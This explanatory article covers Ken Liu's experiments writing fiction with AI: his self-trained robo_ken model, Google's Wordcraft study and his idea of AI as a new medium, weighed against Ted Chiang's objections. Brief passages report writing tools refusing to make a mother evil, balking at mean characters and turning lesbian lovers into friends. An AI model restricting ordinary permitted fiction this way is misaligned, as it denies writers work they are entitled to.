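# Ken Liu on AI as a creative tool and on writing with machines

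## Ken Liu and the model he trained on his own fiction

Ken Liu is an American writer of science fiction and fantasy, a translator, and a former programmer and lawyer. He has written stories with two AI systems, one he built in 2020 and one Google lent him in 2022, and he argues that AI can serve writers as a tool and may in time become an art form of its own. He moved from Lanzhou, in northwest China, to the United States at eleven. His story "The Paper Menagerie" (2011) was the first work of fiction to win the Hugo, Nebula and World Fantasy awards, and his English version of Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem* was the first translated novel to win a Hugo. *Short Fiction*, the bibliography on his website, lists more than 150 stories. He has also written the Dandelion Dynasty, a four-volume fantasy in which engineering takes the place of magic. In Illinois Public Media's *Sci-fi author Ken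 Liu on his writing, AI, and sentient toasters*, he describes going from an English degree to a programming job at Microsoft, then to a start-up, then to corporate law, and then to testifying as a computer science expert in technology lawsuits. He wrote and translated on the side for about twenty years before becoming a full-time writer in 2017.

Liu treats these as versions of the same job. Code, contracts and stories are all symbols that someone arranges to get a result, he says in Connecticut Public's *Author Ken Liu on AI, reality, and the world we're building*. His views on AI all rest on the premise that technology expresses human nature and is in no way opposed to it. In ChinaTalk's *Ken Liu on AI and Freedom*, a May 2026 interview, he points out that someone who does long division on paper moves part of their thinking outside their head and then takes it back in. He thinks language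 models continue that habit. Speaking to Lee (2025), he borrows the economist W. Brian Arthur's idea that technology is a kind of language and that inventions express the values of the people who make them. This applies to the thumbscrew as well as the printing press, so it doesn't help anyone judge whether a given machine is a good idea. Liu seems content with that, since he also told Lee that AI could make people both more and less human. But the premise does rule out the view that writers give up something human merely by using a machine.

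### Language models, training and temperature

A language model is a program trained on text to predict what comes next. It can use these predictions to generate text by picking a likely next item, adding it to the text, and predicting again.

A neural network makes the predictions through a long series of multiplications and additions that use adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are random too. During training, the program receives real text, assigns a probability to every possible next item, and then has its weights adjusted to make the item that came next slightly more probable. The chain rule from calculus gives the direction in which to adjust each weight. After enough rounds, the weights contain a great deal of information about the patterns in the training text, but none about text the program never received.

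Temperature is a setting that controls how random the choices are. Suppose that after the letters "th" a model gives "e" a probability of 60%, "a" 30% and "r" 10%. At a temperature of 1, the program draws from those odds. For any other temperature *T*, it raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. At 0.5, "e" rises to about 78% and "r" drops to 2%. At 2, "e" falls to 47% and "r" rises to 19%. Text generated at low temperatures is safe and repetitive, and raising the temperature adds surprises, most of which are useless.

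### Building robo_ken

Liu built his first writing machine some time before 2000. It was a script that produced scraps of verse for his email signatures, using Markov chains built from the collected works of Emily Dickinson and Edna St. Vincent Millay. A Markov chain here is a table of which words follow each word, and how often. If "the" comes before "bee" three times in the poems and before "grave" once, then a script that has just printed "the" will print "bee" next about three times out of four. In the simplest form, each word depends only on the one before it, so the result may sound like poetry for only about half a line.

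He kept up with the field after that, followed other people's experiments in generating novels by computer, and studied the theory of neural networks, but he still had never written a story with one. In Uncanny Magazine's *Ken Liu*, an interview from 2020, he says desperation changed his mind. For months of the pandemic he couldn't write any fiction. He begged for repeated extensions and began to fear that he would never write again. With two weeks to go before he missed yet another deadline, he decided to try writing a story with a neural network.

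Liu spent a week on a crash course to learn what tools were available. His graphics cards couldn't handle anything elaborate, so he built a very simple neural network with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, and named it robo_ken. He trained it for about five days. If the training began after the course ended, he had about two of his fourteen days left for the story.

Liu trained robo_ken on all the fiction he had ever written and nothing else, partly for legal reasons. Liu, who is a lawyer, wanted to avoid the copyright complications that text from the internet would have created for the model's output. Using only his own work gave him clear ownership of the output but greatly reduced its quality. All his fiction up to then probably came to no more than a few million words, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-3, a widely discussed model that year, on about 300 billion words and pieces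 of words.

The network also worked at the lowest possible level. Its vocabulary consisted of single letters, and all it could do was predict the next one. A model like that has to pick up spelling before it can pick up anything else, and it has no units for words or sentences, let alone for characters. Liu gave it seed words to start from, among them "winter", "books", "hope" and "sunlight", and watched the text come out. Some of it included words that do not exist, such as "nostellance". Some of it was spelled perfectly and still made no sense:

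> They looked for him, imitating our belly. Why would he be convinced?

Liu was disappointed at first, because he had wanted something that could help him write and the model was far less capable than GPT-3. Then he reread the output as raw material. He could see his own themes and diction in it, recombined in ways he would not have come up with. He kept the program running, raising and lowering the temperature, and eventually noticed that the most coherent bits tended to sound like slightly twisted advice.

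Liu took the list form from "250 Things an Architect Should Know", an essay he had often returned to by the architecture critic Michael Sorkin, who had died of COVID-19 that year. A list suits a weak model because each item has to hold up for only one line, readers don't expect the lines to connect, and a strange item among sensible ones looks deliberate. A letter-level network couldn't sustain a plot, but it could produce an odd sentence if someone was willing to read through many bad ones to find it.

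### What the model contributed to "50 Things"

The result was Liu's *50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know*, published in November 2020. It opens with an obituary for WHEEP-3, an AI famous for its criticism of AI, and closes with WHEEP-3's list of fifty things other AIs should know. Liu came up with the list first. He then asked himself what sort of AI would produce it and who would have a love-hate relationship with that AI, and he based the obituary on his answers.

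About 10% of the final text came from robo_ken, and most of that went into the list. The story is roughly 1,600 words long and the list just under 400, so the model contributed about 160 words. Even if all of them were in the list, Liu would still have written more than half of it. He has said that the model wrote his favourite line, "I never expected to sell my rational numbers," which he left unchanged and doesn't quite understand.

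Liu himself wrote the passages that look most like machine output, so a reader who judged by the feel of the prose would probably have misattributed both his text and the machine's. In the story, WHEEP-3 generates thousands of "seeds", strings of near-words and broken grammar that researchers then feed to other AIs. Liu composed these by studying the patterns in robo_ken's output, exaggerating the weirdness, and adding typing errors and visual noise.

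The plot centers on the same confusion. WHEEP-3's creator, Jody Reynolds Tran, publishes a book under her own name and later produces logs showing that the machine wrote every word. Years afterwards, she announces that she wrote nearly all of the seeds. The dispute goes to court, and she eventually withdraws the claim and calls it performance art. Liu settled the question for his own story in an author's note, where he gives the 10% figure and says who wrote the seeds.

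The network got Liu writing when he was blocked, and by his account nothing else had. But Liu chose the training text and the seed words, set the temperature, threw most of the output away, spotted the pattern, found the form and wrote nine tenths of the words. A sceptic could say that shuffling his old sentences would have worked as well, since writers have long used chance to get unstuck. The best reply is that robo_ken produced new sentences that still sounded a little like him, and he says this mix of familiar and foreign prompted him to write. One story by one author can't show whether shuffled sentences would have worked too, or how much credit the network deserves.

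Liu has come to think less of the model. In November 2025, in The Star's *Silkpunk creator Ken Liu takes on AI, modernity and what it means*, he called it a silly model that he had built as an experiment and used to motivate himself. He said one person's writing is not enough data to train anything coherent, but he still credited the model's babbling with provoking him into writing the story. The story was a finalist for the Locus Award, and two year's-best anthologies included it. It is also the last story in Liu's collection *The Passing of the Dragon and Other Stories*, published in September 2026.

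### What a model of one writer would need

The same collection includes "Idols", a story Liu published some months before he built robo_ken. Runalong The Shelves' *The Passing of the Dragon and Other Stories by Ken Liu* (2026) describes it as the story of a man who asks his father for advice, where the father turns out to be an AI copy of a dead man the son never really knew. Corporate lawyers in the story use similar copies of jurors and judges to game their trials. The reviewer concluded from it that asking a machine for answers may only build an echo chamber.

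People have since made such copies of Liu by training models on his interviews. He told ChinaTalk that when they asked the models for his opinions, the results were "garbage" and sounded nothing like him. He explained that for everything he says, there are ten things he has decided not to say. A model trained on his published work has no record of what he rejected, so it will produce sentences that he would have thought of and crossed out.

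His complaint about robo_ken was that it had too little text, but here he objects to the kind of text, a problem that another fifty novels would not fix.

Liu is partly right. Training on published work does teach a model something about what a writer avoids, because making the words on the page more likely makes the alternatives less likely. A model trained only on Liu's fiction would rarely produce a limerick, for example. But it can't learn from that fiction which sentences he cut even though they sounded exactly like him, and writers use most of their judgement on such sentences. Researchers have since fine-tuned large models on single authors, giving existing models further training on a small, chosen set of texts, to test how far a stronger model can get with finished books alone.

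Liu's remedy is the "egolet," a personal AI trained on its owner's private choices and wholly under the owner's control. A painter's egolet would learn from the whole process, including why the painter chose one stroke over another, which strokes they covered up, and what they did first and last. Liu makes the same case in his novel *All That We See or Seem* (2025). Archival Modernist's *To Look Inside Sealed Boxes* (2026), a reader's essay on the book, quotes a passage in which early generative AI, trained on finished works, produces caricatures of the masters. Style, on this account, is how an artist decides what to reject, so egolets also learn from deleted scenes and painted-over brushstrokes.

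The novel's example is Talos, a personal AI that its heroine, Julia Z, built herself and runs on her own hardware. Julia is a hacker in a near-future Boston who goes looking for a missing artist. Most people around her subscribe to a company's personal AI, and the company keeps the data. Talking to Talos is like talking to herself at different ages, and she uses it to examine and criticise her own thinking, write code and watch her security cameras.

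Control matters so much to Liu because an egolet would have to be trained on its owner's drafts, second thoughts and the things the owner chose to keep hidden. He says nobody would ever give those to Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, so the commercial assistants will never be any good as copies of a person. This is the weakest step in the argument, because plenty of writers already keep all their drafts on some company's servers. Liu himself says elsewhere in the same interview that people built today's surveillance society voluntarily, by gradually trading privacy for convenience, and that most of them are quite happy with it.

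The amount of training data is also a problem. Robo_ken met Liu's conditions for control, since he trained it himself on his own computer with his own data, but it was incoherent. Adding ten rejected sentences for every published one would turn the few million words into a few tens of millions, still thousands of times fewer than GPT-3 had in 2020. A working egolet would almost certainly have to start from a large model that someone else had trained on other people's writing, then be trained further on the owner's drafts. The owner could run it at home and keep the drafts private, but wouldn't have the total control of the training that Liu also asks for.

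## Writing a story with Google's Wordcraft

Two years after robo_ken, Liu wrote a story with a much larger model that he had not trained. In 2022 Google paid him and twelve other published writers to try Wordcraft, its experimental text editor for fiction. Each had eight weeks to write a story of 1,000 to 1,500 words, as Ippolito, Yuan and colleagues explain in *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant* (2022). In the two closest earlier studies, professional writers had less than two hours with the software.

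The group included novelists, poets, comedians and game designers. Some had never used a language model, while Liu and a few others had already experimented with one. Each writer kept a journal of what surprised or frustrated them and sat for two 45-minute interviews, one before starting and one after handing in the story. The researchers gave no tutorial and set no rule about how much of the machine's text to keep, because they wanted to see what writers would do on their own. They identified participants by their initials, so Liu's remarks appear under "KL".

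### How Wordcraft turned a request into a prompt

Wordcraft looked like an ordinary word processor. A writer with an empty page could ask it for story ideas. Once there was some text, one control continued it from the cursor. Others expanded a selected phrase, suggested replacements for it, or rewrote it to follow an instruction such as "to be funnier". The writer could also type in any request or talk to a chatbot.

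LaMDA, a Google language model trained on public dialogue and web documents, generated all of the text. Google had built LaMDA for conversation and had not trained it to expand a phrase in a short story, but it could do so when Wordcraft gave it examples.

Suppose a writer has a story about a fairy who must retrieve the last surviving copy of some software. The writer selects the word "software" and asks for an elaboration. Wordcraft assembles a prompt, which the writer never sees. It begins with four worked examples. The first has a one-sentence story ("The long shadow of the tree crept up the sidewalk"), an instruction to describe the tree, and a description of an old oak. The other three follow the same pattern with a car, a Saturday and an accident in a laboratory. Wordcraft then adds the writer's own story and an instruction to describe "software", and leaves the answer blank. LaMDA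 predicts what comes next, as any language model does, and after four descriptions the most likely continuation is a fifth. Here it produced an old program from the 1990s, a game called "Oregon Trail".

Researchers call this in-context learning. The examples in the prompt shape the model's output without changing its weights, sometimes in ways nobody intended. Several of Wordcraft's worked examples contained the name Sarah, so the tool tried to put a Sarah into every participant's story. The writers noticed such effects but couldn't find the cause. Several asked to see and edit the prompts and to set the randomness of the output. Liu had been able to adjust the randomness of robo_ken's output by changing the temperature.

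### What Liu did with it

Liu at first hoped the tool would suggest alternative phrasings and let him tell it to draw its references from outside North America. He ended up mostly using the chatbot, which he called "kind of great" as a thesaurus, quotation finder and general research assistant. For example, he asked it for a verb that means bolting forward.

A program that makes things up is safe to use as a thesaurus, since a professional writer can tell at a glance whether a verb fits. Using it to find quotations is much riskier, because LaMDA could produce a plausible quotation that nobody ever said, and Liu would have had to look up each one elsewhere to be sure. Another participant, the short story writer Wole Talabi, found the chatbot too inaccurate to help in most contexts. The chatbot also made promises it could not keep, such as telling Liu that it would get back to him "in a few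 days".

Wordcraft can make things up, which is an advantage when the writer wants something that doesn't exist. Liu asked it for lists of things for sale in a shop. He also asked it to name the syndrome in which someone falsely believes that a child is trapped inside an ATM. According to Google Research, it answered "Phantom Rescue Syndrome". That's a pretty good name, and it couldn't be factually wrong because the syndrome isn't real.

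Many of the other writers also ended up asking for lists. The novelist Robin Sloan had planned a locked-room mystery with the AI as the detective. Sloan (2022), in *Author's note*, calls the attempt an "absolute crash and burn" because the model lost track of what was happening after a few paragraphs. He switched to a story that needed a long list of grisly deaths in a fantasy saga and let the AI supply them, including "Captain Cirrus, trampled by a hippopotamus". Liu had made the same discovery about lists in 2020 with a far weaker model.

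To write the story, Liu used the "Yes, and" rule from improvised theatre, where performers accept what their partner has said and add to it. He accepted LaMDA's odd suggestions and built on them. He described this as a way to "force myself to go down routes I wasn't thinking of exploring". The game writer Aaron Winslow also got his best results when he let the tool's suggestions guide him, and his worst when he already had an idea.

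Liu's finished story, "Evaluative Soliloquies", which he dates to November 2, 2022, is one of the thirteen on the website of Google's *Wordcraft Writers Workshop*. Ippolito and colleagues put Liu among the participants who used the tool mainly for ideas and wrote most of the text themselves. They give no percentage, but the better model may well have contributed no larger a share of the words than robo_ken's 10%. Liu included some ChatGPT text in a later story, "Good Stories", according to Publishers Weekly's *The Digital Aesthete*.

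### Magical thinking as a method

"Yes, and" treats the previous line as an offer from someone who meant something by it, but LaMDA meant nothing by its lines. Liu knew this and wrote in his journal that "attributing intention to LaMDA is a form of magical thinking", but added that he needed it anyway, as a kind of mental scaffolding for composing the story.

A false belief presumably helps because it changes what the writer does with a strange sentence. A writer who takes the sentence as noise will sensibly delete it and ask for another, but one who thinks someone meant it has to work out why, and the explanation may turn into a character or a piece of plot. Liu had already done this in 2020, when he read robo_ken's babble as slightly twisted advice and then invented the AI that would give it. While drafting, he only has to act as if someone meant the words, without actually believing it.

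Not every writer needed the scaffolding. The poet Diana Hamilton avoided the chatbot because she disliked the "pretense" of talking with someone, and Winslow thought of Wordcraft as a successor to the typewriter. The novelist Ernest Hebert, by contrast, named the AI Rain Man. All of them finished their stories, so Liu's remark establishes at most how he himself works.

### Good writing as transgression

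Liu also told the researchers that writing good enough to make a reader stop is "transgressive", and that a good writing partner must be too. Ippolito and colleagues connected this to Google's fine-tuning of LaMDA on conversations that human annotators had labelled safe and sensible. The poet Michelle Taransky found the software "very reluctant to generate people doing mean things".

Sloan had a related complaint, that Wordcraft was "too SENSIBLE", and by sensible he meant predictable and clichéd. Allison Parrish, a poet and programmer, called such models inherently conservative. Their training text stops at some date, and they have no way to get past its biases and blind spots. Nelly Geraldine García-Rosas ran into one of these when she tried to write a lesbian romance, and the tool kept proposing a male character or turning the lovers into friends. When the journalist Karen Hao argued on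 a PEN America (2026) panel that AI can generate text only by looking backward, Liu agreed. He said a writer's goal is to invent a new language for stories only they can tell, and that the models are trying to do the opposite. (The magical thinking is evidently a hard habit to break.)

Taransky blames safety training, which a company could change, while Parrish blames learning from existing text at all, which no language model can avoid. Which of these makes the fiction tame?

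In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut off 3,023 *New Yorker* stories partway through and had four versions of one model, OLMo, finish them. The first version had only been trained to predict text. The other three came from successive stages of the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A classifier then labelled the main emotion of every sentence.

| Share of sentences | Human authors | Prediction only | After all later training |
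|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | about 20% | about 47% | about 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | about 21% | about 33% | about 13% |
| Neutral | about 29% | about 13% | about 45% |

The model that had only learned from existing text wrote more conflict than the humans did. Later training reduced the conflict to far less than in the original stories. This suggests, as Taransky's complaint does, that the tameness comes from the later training rather than from learning on existing text. Parrish's point about blind spots still holds, since a model can write plenty of conflict and still turn lesbian lovers into friends.

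The experiment doesn't show that safety training in particular is to blame, because the later stages of training also teach a model to follow instructions and to produce answers that people prefer, and Li and colleagues couldn't separate these effects. Elkins (2026), in *The AI-Fiction Paradox*, likewise treats the idea that safety training discourages transgression as a hypothesis. She adds that the same model writes markedly different fiction depending on how people access and prompt it. The model without those later stages isn't desirable as it stands either, because its style varied about six times as much as that of the human stories.

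Loosening the rules on content might not help much either. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that restrictions on sensitive and explicit material still spoil the experience for some people who generate fiction, and that leading models may soon be less restrictive. But a model can write an explicit scene that is still entirely predictable. Liu seems to mean transgression that upsets a reader's expectations, which is much harder to get by removing a filter.

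### Whose sentences are these?

Parrish, Hebert and the writer Joseph Mosconi had a more practical worry, that Wordcraft might suggest someone else's sentences. Language models can memorise long stretches of their training text, and a professional who publishes a copied passage risks their reputation even if they didn't know it was copied. Parrish searched the web for each suggestion before she used it. This catches word-for-word copies of indexed pages, but misses close paraphrases and passages from obscure books that never went online.

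Liu had avoided this problem with robo_ken by training it only on his own fiction. With Wordcraft, he gave up that protection for a model that could write a coherent sentence. Writing most of the story himself would have reduced the risk, though borrowed ideas are harder to spot than borrowed sentences.

### What later models have fixed

Thirteen people is a small sample, and Ippolito and colleagues acknowledge that it leaned toward people who already had opinions about AI and writing. Google built the tool, paid the writers and analysed their feedback, but the result is hardly an advertisement, since no participant found Wordcraft entirely suitable and Sloan wrote that the AI "did not make a useful or pleasant writing partner". More seriously, the study can't separate the faults of LaMDA from those of the editor. Sarah clearly came from the editor, but the bland prose could have come from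 either, because the researchers suspected that their own worked examples were too simple.

LaMDA could take in at most 1,024 tokens at a time, or about 770 English words, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The four worked examples for elaboration took up about 220 of those words, leaving room for perhaps 550 words of the writer's story, around half the length of the shortest story Google had asked for. When a story ran longer than that, Wordcraft had to cut either the examples or the story, which is probably why Sloan's detective lost track of the plot.

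Later models have removed this limit. *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026) tested a new Google writing tool with 42 experts, mostly from theatre, film and television. The tool ran on Gemini 2.5, which can take in two million tokens, about two thousand times as many as LaMDA. Writers can upload a whole script, and many praised the way the tool broke an idea into scenes. But even with the whole story available, the tool could still lose track of it. One playwright found that a character locked up in scene 3 was free in scene 6.

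Participants' complaints about tameness were much like those in 2022. They called the writing "generic", "corny" and "creative 101", and one said the tool refused to make a mother evil. This is again a Google study of a Google tool, and the model dates from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Fine-tuning may at least fix the voice. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) uses "expert-level" in its full title to describe writing from models fine-tuned on an author's complete works, though the passages were only 200 to 450 words long. The Fabula writers used an ordinary Gemini model without this fine-tuning.

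Professionals still seem to divide the work roughly as Liu did. Several participants in the Fabula study would use the tool for early ideas and then write the script themselves. *TombWriter* (2026) cites a seven-month study by Grigis and De Angeli in which playwrights used AI throughout but insisted that the creative effort was theirs alone. Most eventually rejected AI as unsuitable for writing plays.

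As models become more coherent, they make fewer of the strange suggestions that Liu built on, which is a drawback for anyone who works by "Yes, and". Mosconi already preferred the older, smaller GPT-2 in 2022, finding its mistakes the interesting part. Mirowski and colleagues concede that their automatic quality checks, which penalise inconsistency, may filter out the glitches that experienced writers use. Two of their experts asked for an "absurdity dial" or more non sequiturs. Temperature is the closest setting to such a dial, but Elkins points out that more surprising word choices don't add up to a surprising plot.

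## AI as a new medium, by comparison with the camera

The writers who tried Wordcraft and Fabula were making stories and scripts, forms far older than AI. Liu calls this using AI as a tool. He is more interested in AI as a medium, an art form of its own with works that would be impossible in any other. He makes the case by comparing AI with the camera in "The Cinematograph and the Noematograph", an essay published in the online magazine Big Think and dated April 8, 2025, on his website. He had lectured on the same comparison a year earlier (Stanford Symbolic Systems Program, *Ken Liu on The Artistic Machine*, 2024).

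The camera has been both a tool and a medium. Someone who films a play from in front of the stage is using the camera as a tool, and gets an inferior copy of the play. Film became a medium when people began to do things with it that theatre could not. Liu's examples, in a conversation quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, are reaction shots, cuts and montages, which give viewers views they could not get from any seat in a theatre.

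Most of what people now do with AI is like using a camera to film a play. Xinhua's *From imagined worlds to immersive experiences, AI reshapes China's sci-fi landscape* (2026) describes a prize-winning science fiction project by Chen Yuan, a university teacher. His team gave AI tools hand-drawn designs and photographs of the mountains of western Sichuan, and the tools produced pictures of a ruined future Earth. This presumably saved the team a great deal of money on visual effects, but a well-funded studio could have made the same pictures without AI.

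Liu's essay describes the Lumière brothers' screening in Paris in December 1895, where a few dozen people paid to see a handful of films, each less than a minute long. The first showed workers leaving a factory. Nobody in the room could have predicted close-ups, thrillers or film stars from these films, and Liu thinks AI is at the same stage. In an interview with the South China Morning Post's SCMP Plus, which The Star republished, he said it may take decades for people to work out what new kinds of art AI makes possible.

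### A camera for points of view

Liu compares AI to the camera by what each one records. He says film captures actuality, the things that happened in front of the lens, while generative AI captures subjectivity, the particular point of view from which someone thinks, reads or writes. Liu, who is also a translator, reached this view through an experiment with translation.

In January 2025 Liu asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, to translate a four-line poem by Chen Zi'ang, a seventh-century poet of the early Tang dynasty. The poet climbs a terrace, sees nobody before him and nobody after him, thinks of how endless heaven and earth are, and weeps. Liu asked for a literal version, then one closer to how Chinese readers understand the poem, and then versions by translators with declared agendas.

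The opening line leaves a translator a lot of room. Word for word, it reads "front, not see, ancient people". A literal translator might write "Ahead, I do not see the ancients", which leaves an English reader wondering why anyone would expect to. Chinese readers usually know that Chen was a military adviser whose commander had ignored him, and that the terrace was associated with a king famous for recognising talent. For them the line means something closer to "The wise rulers of the past are gone, and I never met one". A translator who hated monarchy could write "There never were any good kings". That would be a bad translation, but it shows that the Chinese leaves open whether the past was any better.

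Liu found each translation bland but the set illuminating. Both reactions make sense. Each version is a mediocre translation of a great poem, but a reader who compares them can see what each agenda adds and what the original leaves open.

Liu had kept the poem fixed and moved the point of view around it, much as a photographer walks around a statue. That gave him the idea of a machine that records points of view and plays them back on request. He named it the noematograph, from *noema*, a Greek word for the content of a thought, and the cinematograph, the Lumières' combined camera and projector.

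When nobody tells a model to take a stance, it defaults to what Liu calls a null subjectivity, an averaged and inoffensive voice. This would explain the bland suggestions that annoyed the Wordcraft writers. Similarly, the novelist Chen Qiufan finds AI works "too smooth" when literature needs "friction", according to the headline over his interview in *Can Chinese sci-fi find its next breakthrough after Three-Body?* (Li, 2026). Liu's term is a little misleading, though, because an inoffensive voice still has a point of view. As the OLMo experiment suggests, much of it probably comes from the later stages of training.

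### An art of taking part

Liu also noticed that people enjoy making things with AI but rarely enjoy what others make with it. He suggested to ChinaTalk that this is because AI is a "desire-fulfilling machine". Someone who wants a film of their favourite novel starring their favourite actors will never get it from a studio, but may get it from a model. Nobody else will want to watch that film, because it fulfils only that person's desire.

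He infers that art in the new medium will be more about taking part than about finished works. The translation experiment fits this well, because Liu learned something by choosing the agendas and comparing the results, while a stranger given one of the printouts would have learned very little. In his novel *All That We See or Seem*, the missing artist practices an invented art of this kind, using AI to help large audiences dream together.

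A duller explanation is that the things people make with AI aren't very good. People also enjoy taking holiday photographs and looking at their own, but not looking at other people's, and nobody concludes from this that holiday photography is a new medium whose art lies in taking the pictures. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to make a work with AI that strangers enjoy when they take part but not when they only watch. Video games and tabletop role-playing games show that people can make such works without language models.

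The comparison with cinema is also weakest here. The audience in 1895 had paid to watch something other people had made, and by Liu's own account people don't want that from AI.

### Engravers, scribes and cheap pictures

Liu also uses the camera to answer the fear that AI will bury human art under slop, meaning low-quality, mass-produced material. He told ChinaTalk that before photography a person might see a few hundred images in a lifetime, all made by hand. Now people see hundreds of thousands a day, he said. He must be counting the frames of videos, since that is several images every waking second. Most of these images are slop by any standard, but people still paint and still go to look at paintings.

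Some of the cheap photographs also met a need that painters had not. The best-known portrait of Jane Austen is a poor sketch by her sister, because families like theirs did not hire portrait painters. Cameras let middle-class families afford portraits, and eventually everybody had selfies. Liu expects AI to meet a similar need by producing stories for a single reader that no author would write.

The camera put some artists out of work. Liu thinks it hit engravers hardest, though the usual story is about painters. Before photography, someone who wanted to print copies of a painting needed an engraver to redraw it as lines on a metal plate. According to the Daily Tribune (2025), Liu, who is a translator himself, told an audience that the engraver "was like a translator". He also gave the older example of scribes, who had to decide where to divide the words and how to read the sentences when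 they copied texts by hand. The printing press replaced all of their readings with one, and Liu said this "eliminated that art".

Art as a whole survived the press and the camera, but some particular arts did not. Liu's history therefore supports only the claim that machines don't end art as a whole, which may not much comfort a novelist who worries about AI.

Generative AI also affects more of the arts than photography did, because it produces text, images, music and video, while a camera makes only pictures. Painters who lost portrait commissions could move toward things the camera did badly, but it is less clear where artists can move when a machine does a passable job of everything. Liu answers that artists bring back visions of their own and don't exist to satisfy anyone's desires, so people will want both their work and what AI makes. Readers may well want both, but writers could still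 earn less.

### Chiang's objection

Ted Chiang, the science fiction writer whose "Story of Your Life" became the film *Arrival*, has made the best-known case against AI art, and he addresses photography directly. *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (Chiang, 2024) starts from the claim that art results from making many choices. A writer of a ten-thousand-word story makes roughly ten thousand of them. Someone who types a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred, and the program must fill in the other 99%. Chiang argues that it can either average what other writers did, which is bland, or mimic one writer, which is derivative. In a later talk, transcribed in *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention* (Erickson, 2025), he calls art "a concentrated form of intention". On this view, generative AI spreads a little intention over a lot of output.

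Liu's experiment supports the diagnosis. ChatGPT produced the average when he asked for nothing in particular and mimicry when he named an agenda, and he found all of it bland. He and Chiang disagree about whether the blandness is permanent.

Chiang grants that photography probably didn't look like an art at first either, because there seemed to be nothing to choose. You set up the camera and waited. Over time people found a vast number of choices in it, which you can see by comparing an amateur's pictures with a professional's. He doubts that anyone will find as many choices in a text box.

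Liu accepts most of this. In May 2026 he told ChinaTalk that typing a prompt and taking what comes out involves no craft, and that interesting art will come "then and only then" when artists have fine controls. A photographer can set the exposure, pose the subject and frame the shot. Liu wants similar control over models, including a way to choose an exact position in latent space. A model represents each thing it can produce as a long list of numbers, which acts as its coordinates in latent space, and similar things are generally close together. A prompt gets you to roughly the right area, and Liu would like to be able to make small, deliberate moves from there. He would also like to control the chain of associations that leads a model from a request to a result.

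Chiang describes much the same requirement in terms of interface design. A pilot's yoke has more degrees of freedom than a steering wheel because a plane can move in more ways than a car, and an image can vary in far more ways than either. A good control must also be predictable, so that a practised user knows what each adjustment will do. Short prompts have too few degrees of freedom, and their effects are too hard to predict.

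Chiang gives the film director Bennett Miller as an exception. Miller generated more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, to arrive at twenty for a gallery show, repeatedly revising his prompts and having the program rework the results. Chiang thinks a person who worked that way with a sufficiently fine-grained program would deserve to be called an artist. *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art* (2024), a reply to the essay, accuses him of leaving no room for the many ways someone might use the technology. That is an overstatement, since he makes an allowance for Miller's approach.

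Miller made about 5,000 images for each one he kept, but the way he worked matters more than the number. Picking the best of 5,000 finished images would amount to about twelve yes-or-no decisions, because halving 5,000 twelve times leaves roughly one. If the images instead came four at a time and he built each round on his choice from the last, he would have made two such decisions in each of 1,250 rounds, or 2,500 in all, not counting anything he typed. This measure is crude, since some decisions matter far more than others, but someone who guides the work at every step clearly contributes much more than someone who only picks from the results.

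Chiang's reason for not expecting the controls to arrive is commercial. Miller couldn't get comparable results from later versions of DALL-E, and Chiang suspects that OpenAI has little interest in a product that takes months of work to make one picture. Companies sell these programs on how little effort they need. This is a good argument about what companies will build, but a weaker one about what artists can build for themselves.

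The media theorist Lev Manovich, in *a medium that thinks*, is doubtful for a different reason. The model makes so many decisions on its own that a designer can't use it to place every element of a book cover exactly. He guesses that only a minority of creative work can tolerate this lack of control. If artists could control every detail, they would have something close to Photoshop, and it would be harder to say what the AI was contributing.

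Chiang has a better argument about prose. In *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, he points out that a writer's medium is sentences, and says he can't picture a technology that would give a writer more control over them. A writer with a pencil can already put any word anywhere. Finer controls could free a film-maker without a budget, but a writer already has the finest possible control over a short story by writing it. This seems right, and it means that if AI does become a medium for writers, the works will have to be something other than stories on a page, such as Liu's art of taking part.

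These objections hardly apply to either of the stories Liu wrote with machines. Chiang doesn't object to writers using software for inspiration, as Philip K. Dick used the I Ching, a Chinese book of divination, to plot *The Man in the High Castle*. But he doubts that anyone needs to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to replace a deck of tarot cards. Liu spent far less on Robo_ken, which he trained on his own computer.

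More recently Chiang has objected to the word "tool". He told Charlie Jane Anders, in *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype* (2026), that AI's boosters call it just a tool, like a hammer, while insisting that it will be "transformative in a way that hammers are not". Liu also makes both claims. He can defend this because the camera was a tool for copying paintings and also transformed what people could make. But he can't use the modest claim to support the large one, because a novelist's ability to use a chatbot as a thesaurus is no evidence that a new art form is coming.

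### Does a model capture a point of view?

When the Lumières filmed the factory gate, light from the workers left a mark on the film, which could not have shown workers who weren't there. A language model has no such contact with anyone's mind. Its weights are shaped by what people wrote, and it can extend the patterns in that writing to cases nobody wrote about. Even if no anti-monarchist has ever translated Chen Zi'ang, a model will produce the anti-monarchist version in seconds.

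"Capture" therefore looks like the wrong word, and Liu supplies some of the best evidence against it, starting with his complaint to ChinaTalk about the models trained on his interviews. In the same conversation he argues, following the Daoist philosopher Laozi, that language is only a shadow of reality, and that a model working from language is reconstructing a dragon from its tracks. Such a model hasn't captured the reality behind the language.

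Chiang would go further. In *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word*, Toohey (2026) reports his example of a model writing a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan. Nobody supposes that either man is present. Chiang argues that if the characters are instead "a helpful AI chatbot" and a user, and a person types the user's lines, the chatbot is still as fictional as the Caesar in the first conversation.

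Liu can agree with all of that. He told ChinaTalk that the models are intelligent but have no consciousness or subjectivity of their own, and a camera doesn't have to run to film a runner. Fictional points of view aren't a fatal problem either, because novelists have always worked with invented ones. A good enough imitation may be enough for art, but it wouldn't be for an egolet, which is supposed to resemble an actual person who can check the likeness.

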